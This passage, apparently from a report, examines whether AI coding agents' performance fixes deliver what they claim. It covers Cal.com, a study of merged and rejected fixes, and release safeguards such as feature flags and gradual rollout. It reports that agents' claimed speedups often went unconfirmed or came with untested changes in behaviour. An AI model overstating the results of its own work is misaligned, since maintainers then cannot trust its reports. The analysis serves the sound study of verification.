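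A function in the scheduling program Cal.com took about six seconds to process hundreds of date ranges. The AI agent Devin rewrote it, reported a new time of about 70 milliseconds, and added a test that failed if the function took more than two seconds. One maintainer suggested lowering the limit to one second, another approved the change, and it was merged 1.1 hours after Devin opened it. Nobody reported repeating the measurement. The test would catch a return to the old code, but even with a one-second limit, the new function could become 14 times slower and still pass.

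Qi and colleagues chose 30 rejected fixes that had come with a measured speedup, but could run only 23 of them. They timed the old and new code on the same workload and confirmed the claimed speedup in only six. The other 17 claims may still be true, because each test had only three runs and agents had built most of the workloads, so noise or a poor workload could have hidden a real gain. The six confirmed speedups show that maintainers rejected some real improvements.

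They also ran 30 merged fixes, all of which had changed a test:

| Result for speed | Merged fixes |
|---|---|
| Delivered the improvement | 18 |
| Faster, but by less than claimed | 3 |
| No significant gain, or slower | 9 |

Separately, 14 of the 30 fixes changed the program's behaviour on inputs the tests didn't cover. At least two of these 14 must be among the 18 that delivered their speedup, so at most 16 of the 30 did so without changing behaviour. Some of the differences may be harmless, and 30 is a small sample. But only 37% of all the agents' fixes changed any tests, so these 30 probably had more testing than most.

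Maintainers seem to have given little weight to evidence, since they accepted fixes with tests or measurements no more often than fixes without them. The agent's history in the project mattered much more, with acceptance rising from 31–37% at the low end to 70% at the high end. A good record is a reason to trust an agent somewhat, but it doesn't show whether the next change is faster. Even the simple rule of keeping a change only if it passes the tests and beats a benchmark would have stopped most of the nine useless fixes, provided the benchmark covered the case in question.

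### Releasing to a few users first

Companies can limit the damage from a bad change by controlling how it reaches users. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, reports in *30 to 70 PRs a day* (Fong Jones, 2026) that it releases code about once an hour. Its 12 to 14 daily releases contain around 70 changes in total, of which one to three need reverting or reworking. If a release causes trouble, the next one can include the fix within the hour.

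At that rate, Anthropic's 3,000 changes would have led to roughly 40 to 130 reverts or reworks. Anthropic reports no rollbacks, but the two companies may count differently, because a developer can also fix a faulty change with another ordinary change instead of rolling it back.

Honeycomb's releases contain five or six changes on average, so a slowdown after a release has several possible causes. Feature flags, which turn a piece of new code on or off without a new release, let engineers withdraw one change and leave the rest in place. Honeycomb considers flags especially useful for code written by AI and says they now take less effort to add.

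A flag also allows a gradual release. The company turns the new code on for 1% of users, compares them with everyone else and then raises the share. Both groups use the program at the same time, so a busy afternoon affects them equally, whereas it could distort a before-and-after measurement. The gradual release also tests the change on real data, including the skewed inputs and unusual sizes that a benchmark suite might leave out.

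Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour, a fault spoils one request in a thousand, and engineers take an hour to react. A full release spoils 1,000 requests, while a release to 1% of users spoils 10. But 10 spoiled requests are much easier to overlook than 1,000, so a company that releases to a few users first has to wait longer before it can trust the new code.

None of this makes faults less common before release. As AI came to write most of Honeycomb's new code, merged changes on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74, and incidents grew roughly in proportion. The company now aims to keep each failure easy to contain rather than to keep the number of failures constant.

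### What monitoring finds too late

An alert about a slowdown comes after users have already waited, which may be acceptable if engineers can undo the change within an hour. Wrong answers are worse because many trigger no alert. A date parser that reads 3 April as 4 March raises no error and responds as quickly as before, so a dashboard of errors and response times wouldn't show the mistake. By the time a customer complains, the program may have saved thousands of wrong dates, and restoring the old code won't correct them.

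A company can also use differential testing, sending a copy of live requests to both the old and new versions and comparing the answers, while users get only those of the old version. This doubles the computing needed and is awkward for requests that change stored data, but it tests the new code on inputs that nobody had to devise.

Some faults appear only after a trial release has ended. Several of Jitskit's stores would have worked well for days before they filled up and shut down. Small slowdowns are also hard to see in live traffic. Twenty changes that each make a program 1% slower together make it about 22% slower, but each one may be lost in ordinary day-to-day variation. Engineers then have to search weeks of changes for the causes, and OpenAI's agents identified a cause in only about a third of their investigations. A benchmark with steady timings could have caught some of these slowdowns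 one at a time.

Most open-source libraries run on other people's machines, so their maintainers can't monitor them or switch off a single change. Some of the 19 regressions after Bun's rewrite were found only because users ran into them. Even after maintainers fix a regression, it remains on each machine until someone installs the new version.
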